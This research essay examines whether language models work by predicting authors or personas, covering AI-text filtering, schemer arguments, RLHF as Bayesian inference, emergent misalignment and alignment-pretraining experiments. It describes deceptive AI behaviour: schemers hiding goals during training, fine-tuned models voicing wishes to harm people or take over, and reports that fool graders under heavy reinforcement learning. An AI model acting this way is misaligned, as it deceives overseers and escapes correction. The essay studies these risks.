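Even with perfectly filtered training data, a model might infer something about the present from its own existence. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model trained on past text could assume that any history it predicts must lead to its own existence, and might then predict AI systems again. Talkie does not seem close to this. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as his team can tell, such models aren't yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff date.

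To exclude AI-written text, a cutoff at the end of 2021 makes more sense than one in 1930. Visokay and colleagues' results suggest that the 2021 cutoff would exclude nearly all AI text on the web, while keeping most modern science and the early research on alignment. It would also exclude later discoveries, and that loss would grow every year. Decades of writing about hostile machines would remain, so the model could still represent the possibility of one.

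### Filtering out AI text

Developers could filter AI-written text out of the training corpus and keep recent human writing, including what people say about AI. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that AI systems exist but never write the documents it has to predict.

The hope depends on a very good filter. Suppose AI systems wrote 24% of the pages, and a detector removes 95% of those pages and wrongly removes 1% of the human ones. AI systems then account for only about 1.6% of the remaining pages. But if they are a hundred times as likely as people to write an outstanding answer, an AI is still the more likely author of such an answer, with a probability of about 61%.

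Real filters may do worse on this kind of text, because detectors rely on habits of style that a developer who wants good AI writing has reason to remove. Accuracy also varies by language. Visokay and colleagues found that one detector, Binoculars, identified only about 15% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark. Filters could also remove good human writing. In October 2026, the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI text. The author denies using AI, and there has been no conclusive finding. If she is telling the truth, a filter using that detector would have discarded a prize-winning human text.

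Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a perfect filter for AI-written text could fail, because a hostile superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass as human. They call this perhaps the most serious problem with filtering. It matters less for a model that predicts today's ordinary web, where AI-written advertising is a bigger problem than secret manipulation. Even an imperfect filter would reduce the bland assistant prose, and tags that record each document's source would help.

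### Shorter and smaller requests

A user can also keep each request plausible. If the model predicts one year of a researcher's work rather than twenty, an AI has less time to take over. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to divide a problem into parts and ask for many one-year predictions in parallel.

Running many requests can increase the risk of getting text from a hostile AI. If each request has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such text, 1,000 requests have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. But the chances may not be independent. If the model's predictions already fix whether hostile AI exists in these situations, then either all the answers come from one or none do, and running more requests adds no risk. The user may not know which is the case. A majority vote among the answers would help only if a single hostile answer could do no harm before the vote.

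The simplest remedy is to ask for a less impressive answer. In the example with outstanding answers, suppose the user instead asks for a good answer, which AI systems write 30% of the time and people 10% of the time. If AI systems wrote 5% of the corpus, the probability of an AI author falls from 84% to about 14%. Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for more once a model's output stops improving, for the same reason. The most cautious version of this view is that users should not ask for anything better than a human would be likely to write.

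This gives up much of what made the strategy ambitious. It still works for the homeowner, who needs only a competent engineer, not the best one in history. For alignment research, Hubinger and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller question, such as how to prompt predictive models safely. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so a human author is more plausible. But there may be no safe prompt, and developers who had relied on finding one could lose valuable time.

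### When the AI author behaves well

All these remedies are meant to avoid predicting an AI author, but much of the AI text in recent corpora comes from assistants that developers trained to be helpful and harmless. If a model predicts one of these assistants, it should behave roughly as that assistant would. For an ordinary question, this may be perfectly good, and safer than predicting a random person on the internet. The version of the strategy with fourteen conversations deliberately uses an AI persona.

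Part of the strategy's appeal is that a base model has never been trained on rewards. But a base model that imitates AI assistants can pick up faults the assistants learned from reward training, such as telling people what they want to hear. Its user would then be trusting the assistant's developers, often without knowing which assistant the model is imitating.

Good behavior on ordinary requests is also limited evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones. An outstanding answer may require an AI more capable than any that contributed to the corpus, and the model would have to guess how that AI behaves. Text about AI affects such guesses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI to a corpus, and the resulting models' misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. This suggests that predicting an AI need not lead to bad behavior,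 but it doesn't show how a model would expect a far more capable system to behave.

In some fields, the user can check an answer without trusting its author. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof. Hubinger and colleagues consider restricting a model to such proofs, but point out that people can't express most of what they want from a powerful AI in a form that a computer can check. Someone reading advice about how to live, or a plan for aligning the next generation of AI, would have to judge the reasoning herself, and a skilled deceiver would have written it to convince her. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that reading a hostile superintelligence's text would always be fatal, which is deliberately cautious and probably too strong for a weak model's imitation of one.

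## Whether a trained assistant still works by predicting a persona

A model that writes as a hostile AI may still be a predictor, in which case a better prompt could get it to write as a better author. But a better prompt may not help if the model has goals of its own. Premise 6, that the system is a predictor, is easier to defend for base models than for the post-trained assistants most people use.

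### The simplicity argument

Pre-training adjusts a network until its probabilities fit the corpus, but many kinds of network could fit it equally well. Hubinger and colleagues consider a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world and a deceptive agent, among others. The deceptive agent, also called a schemer, has a goal other than prediction and predicts well during training only to keep developers from changing it. Its output on the corpus could match an honest predictor's exactly, so testing that output can't rule out a schemer.

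They describe two ways that training could produce a schemer. A model might first learn a rough substitute for the intended goal, then come to understand its training before the training has corrected the substitute. From then on, it would behave well to protect the substitute. Alternatively, training might favor whichever successful model has the shortest description, which could be a schemer with a simple goal if the intended goal is complicated. Both routes require an intended goal that is hard to specify, but predicting the next token is a simple goal.

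However, a predictor also needs a rule for what counts as the text it is predicting. The corpus came from a particular procedure for collecting web pages, and a model could extend that procedure in many ways to situations that never arose, such as a web without human writers. A schemer doesn't need this rule, because it can work out as it goes which predictions serve its goal, but it does need a way to judge how well that goal is being met in any situation. Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome depends mainly on whether the predictor's rule or the schemer's way of judging takes longer to describe, and they suggest collecting data by as simple a procedure as possible.

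Small differences in description length could matter a lot. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves the chance that training will find that model. If the predictor's rule takes 60 bits and the schemer's goal takes 50, training is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely to find the schemer. If the lengths are swapped, the predictor is more likely by the same factor. Nobody can measure these lengths to within ten bits, so the argument shows only that training could produce a predictor.

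In an online discussion, one critic asked why the exact way developers collected text should be simpler to specify than the exact way people rated a model's answers. The critic found two of the paper's other reasons more plausible. A schemer has to understand its own situation, which does little to improve predictions of ordinary text. It also has to care about the future, while pre-training scores each prediction separately. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, however, that understanding its own situation will eventually help a model predict better, and that a model that predicts people must already represent long-term planning, which later training could repurpose.

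In the same discussion, one of the paper's researchers first put the chance of scheming from pre-training alone at 1%, then raised it to about 5% to 10%. The critic guessed about 5% for a model powerful enough to replace all human experts. Their estimates are close, but their reasons have different implications. Prediction should stay fairly safe as models improve if it is safe because it is simple, but it will become less safe if its safety depends on models not understanding their situation.

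### Rewards as evidence about a text

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the language model is still a predictor after this training, conditioned on something new. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it is true, developers can choose rewards that select a safe author, much as a user chooses a prompt. If training has instead produced an agent, different rewards may not stop it from pursuing its own goal.

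The mathematical case for it comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. A model that only maximized its reward would write the highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and maximize

J(π) = E[ r(x) ] − β × D_KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, r(x) is the reward for the text x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

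π*(x) = (1/Z) × π₀(x) × exp( r(x)/β )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the prior probability of each text, the reward acts as evidence, and π* is the posterior.

The proof takes one step. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × D_KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents that act over a series of steps.

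In the programmer example, suppose a safe line earns a reward of 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and β is 1. The probability of a safe line rises from 42% to 0.42e / (0.42e + 0.58), or 66%, the same as after a clean opening. But the reward raises the share of careful programmers only to about 30%, compared with 60% after the clean opening, because careless programmers sometimes write safe lines too. A following line without a reward is therefore safe 48% of the time, compared with 66% after the clean opening. Rewarding ten lines would raise the share of careful programmers to about 98%. Rewards can therefore select an author, but only if they cover enough of what distinguishes that author from others.

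The formula describes the best possible result, and actual training may not reach it. The network may be unable to represent π*, or developers may stop training early. Korbak and colleagues also note that their account doesn't yet explain why, in real training, the reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model.

The formula also doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Any distribution that gives every text some probability is optimal for some reward, namely β log(π*/π₀), so even a schemer's output could count as a posterior. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a schemer might arise. A predictor that simulates a very helpful agent contains machinery for pursuing that agent's goals. Training could keep this machinery and discard the rest of the simulation, leaving a model that pursues goals directly.

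Even if training works as the formula describes, the evidence is only as reliable as the reward. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which the people comparing texts agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. The language model can also exploit errors in the reward model. The resulting author is someone whose text the reward model scores highly, which may be a confident impostor rather than a wise person.

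### Quality labels

Developers can avoid some of these doubts by keeping prediction as the objective throughout. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a method similar to one the Codex researchers suggested for code. A reward model scores the training text, developers label the text good or bad by score, and the language model learns to predict text given its label. A user then puts the label for good text in the prompt.

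The study compared five training objectives on three tasks and found that labels gave the best trade-off between following preferences and keeping general ability. Using feedback throughout pre-training also worked much better than using it only in fine-tuning to remove bad habits the model had already learned. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that models trained with labels were also better at resisting attempts to provoke bad output.

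How much a label helps depends on the scorer. In the programmer example, if a scorer labels each line correctly 90% of the time, a line labeled as good code is safe about 87% of the time. But nobody has a scorer this accurate for wisdom, and with a poor one the label would select whatever the scorer wrongly rates as wise.

### The persona selection model

If RLHF works like evidence, as the hypothesis holds, then training a model to give a certain answer should make it write more like whoever would give that answer, even on unrelated topics. Marks and colleagues develop this idea into the persona selection model, in which pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona. On this account, developers should predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

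Proponents' most striking evidence that a trained assistant still predicts a persona is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states. The training examples didn't mention world domination or the number of states, but someone who sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

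A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 2% of programmers are malicious and insert an unrequested security hole half the time, while others do so by accident 1% of the time. Seeing one such hole raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 2% to about 51%. If the user asked for insecure code as an exercise, most programmers of either kind would supply it, so the probability would barely change.

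This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad examples but change the prompts to ask explicitly for bad code. Models trained this way don't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The result is hard to explain if models simply copy the behavior in their training examples, since the insecure code is the same under both sets of prompts.

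Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers at OpenAI studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on the base model underlying GPT-4o, then looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect answers. One feature controlled emergent misalignment especially strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, adjusting this feature by hand increases or reduces the misaligned behavior, and the feature also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

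Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The same directions track changes in character caused by either prompts or further training, which supports treating training as a kind of conditioning. Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant axis", a direction along which a network's activity shifts as it writes more or less like an assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can push a post-trained model away from the assistant end of the axis, and it then behaves less like an assistant.

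These studies show that post-training draws heavily on characters from the corpus. They are weaker evidence that the network is still predicting those characters, because a network that had permanently become one of them might reuse the same features. Marks and colleagues also warn that features learned during pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse.

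### A coin that lands the right way

One of their own experiments complicates this account. They wrote the beginning of a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if it lands heads, or a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

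The researchers ran 50 versions with different tasks, varying which side of the coin went with which task. The post-trained model consistently favored the outcome that led to a task Claude prefers, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%, as a predictor should for a fair coin. The assistant was not speaking at that point, so its preferences had affected someone else's text.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences, the assistant's traits may carry over to every character the network writes, or the network may now predict stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer. A simpler possibility is that training taught the network to avoid any text that leads toward harm. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject when it has to continue a document of instructions for making anthrax, even when the document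 isn't part of a conversation. Repeating the coin test with two harmless tasks, one of which Claude likes less, would help distinguish a preference from a habit of avoiding harmful text.

Other observations look more like prediction. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued the file. They report that in one study, fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. They think the evidence doesn't quite support the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning. They find the persona selection model useful for predicting what assistants do, but are unsure how fully it explains their behavior.

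It is unclear whether anything besides the persona is pursuing goals. At one extreme, the network could be an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that the network is continuing a story in which the assistant becomes corrupt. Marks and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as someone who knows the results and lies, or it could switch to someone whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the topic comes up. Switching would still mislead the user, but examining the characters for dishonesty would not reveal this, because neither of them lies.

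The coin test suggests that a post-trained model will mix the assistant's preferences into any author a user asks it to write as. This could make a reckless author safer, but it could also keep a careful toxicologist from describing a danger plainly if the description resembled text that the assistant avoids.

### Does Qwen3 repeat Qwen3's mistakes?

A model that works by predicting a character should reproduce that character's errors. An informal experiment from 2026 tested whether Qwen3-32B, a post-trained assistant, does this. The researchers generated about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. In one case, the belief was that a particular enzyme complex works without lipoic acid, which it actually needs. They trained the model on the documents and asked it about the enzyme. If the model works by predicting what Qwen3 would say, it should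 give the wrong answer when the prompt identifies it as Qwen3 and the right answer when the prompt identifies it as Claude.

The trained model's answers depended to some extent on the persona in its prompt. It could report Qwen3's supposed error under every prompt, but it made the error itself more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen3, and most often when the prompt asked it to play Qwen3. It repeated harmful errors, such as a false belief about when a toxic gas can form, much less often. The pattern also varied between facts. The model rarely made one harmless error, about hemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen3 prompts.

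When the researchers put some of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model described Qwen3's error but did not repeat it. This result matters most for the strategy because the strategy relies on prompts. The researchers concluded that Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3, with some signs of a predictor, though weaker ones than they had expected.

The experiment's results have other possible interpretations. Training against falsehoods may work like a filter on top of a predictor, blocking the character's errors from its output. The sentence "You are Qwen3" may also act as an instruction to imitate Qwen3, in which case even the positive results wouldn't show that the model normally works by prediction. The experiment also prompted the model to write something worse than its default, whereas a user who asks for a wise author wants something better.

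### From a wise human to an ideal AI

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues advised users to have a model predict humans and avoid predicting AI systems. Developers have since done nearly the opposite by telling the model that it is an AI and trying to give it the character of a good one, as Askell and colleagues did on a small scale with their fourteen conversations.

Marks and colleagues explain why this might work. A model that learns it is an AI draws on the descriptions of AI in its training corpus, including film villains. They once started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. If a model gets its idea of an AI from such texts, developers can supply better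 texts.

They see Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then draws out. This could address the problem with the wise pharmacist, whose good judgment about her own situation was a poor guide for a program running in 5,000 hospitals. An invented AI character can be good at coordinating with its copies and comfortable without lasting memories, which no human author has needed to be. But its inventors have to foresee what it should do, and they can't check their description against a real person who has lived that way.

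Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects a model's behavior by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on a corpus of 550 billion tokens and another on a version with most text about AI removed. They trained two more on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and stories.

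The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant a good action and a bad but tempting one, such as designing its successor to share its own values instead of its developers'. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
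| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and explained why it chose otherwise, which a model trained without text about AI would never have seen. The improvement lasted through ordinary post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the full corpus. Adding the good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

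Other results fit the theory less well. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on the full corpus alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. Training on good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Because the test involves choosing which of two actions an assistant takes, a model could do well by learning how stories about good AI end.

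A larger test gives reason for caution. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents and another on the same number of bad ones, between pre-training and reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the model trained on good documents gave better answers, though the difference was smaller than in their study. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the two models behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

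OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the topic of alignment more prominent. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AI did better, which is the opposite of what a simple version of persona selection would predict. The experiment was limited because it used only this collection of documents and left out safety training. Still, it suggests that a description of good conduct may affect answers about similar situations without becoming part of the model's general character.

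Another attempt used 40,000 model-written stories of about 10,000 words each, in which angelic creatures that are not AI systems always help people. The settings ranged from ancient Egypt to Elizabethan England. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it in the prompt that it was one of these creatures, so that it would not draw on stories about evil machines. The results were mildly positive. Dense, repetitive statements that the creatures are good and that the model is one of them seemed to work better than the stories.

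This is surprising given the evidence that a full story conveys a character better than a short description. Prompting and training may differ because a prompt has to show the model one character well, while training has to connect a trait to a name thousands of times. A story with a plot and scenery may be an inefficient way to do that. The angel also brings back the honesty problem with human personas, because it gives the model a false account of what it is.

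An AI persona with an accurate description avoids that problem, and the large amount of AI text in corpora no longer matters as much. But the main reason for preferring human authors in 2023 was that people have long experience of what other people are like, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI character much more capable than any existing system. The model would therefore have to extrapolate from the constitution and the stories just when the stakes are highest.

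### What heavy reinforcement learning changes

Developers now also reward models for solving mathematical problems, writing working code and completing long tasks, often with far more training than the early RLHF models received. The formula for the optimum shows how this could change a model's behavior. Suppose a base model almost always writes honest reports, but one time in a million writes a report that fools the grader and earns one more point than an honest one. With β at 0.5, the deceptive report becomes about seven times as likely but remains very rare. With β at 0.05, it becomes nearly 500 million times as likely relative to an honest one, and the optimal model writes it more than 99% of the time.

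The result is still mathematically a posterior, but knowing what people usually write no longer helps much in predicting it. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behavior without any persona, as it did in networks that learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game. They expect that much more post-training will create more opportunities for this in language models, especially on tasks that no human character has ever performed, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Their impression is that personas predicted behavior as well in 2025 as before, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but they give no measurement.

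OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AI supports part of this concern. Outside the multiple-choice questions, additional reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the documents did. This training mostly improved the scores, even though it rewarded only mathematics, coding and reasoning. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model behave worse.

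Developers can also reward character traits directly. In another experiment, OpenAI mixed a small share of training on beneficial traits into otherwise standard reinforcement learning, and reports that the model's behavior improved in situations well beyond those it was trained on. According to The Decoder, the traits included truthfulness, fairness, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, and persona selection would explain it too, since someone who is truthful about medicine is probably truthful about law. But a general habit of doing what graders reward could also produce the improvement.

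To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what a model is aiming at, and they can't learn that from good behavior alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. The researchers propose using synthetic documents to give a language model contrasting beliefs, to test whether it seeks reward. A reward-seeking model would give the homeowner with the cracked wall good advice only if the grader could have recognized it as good.
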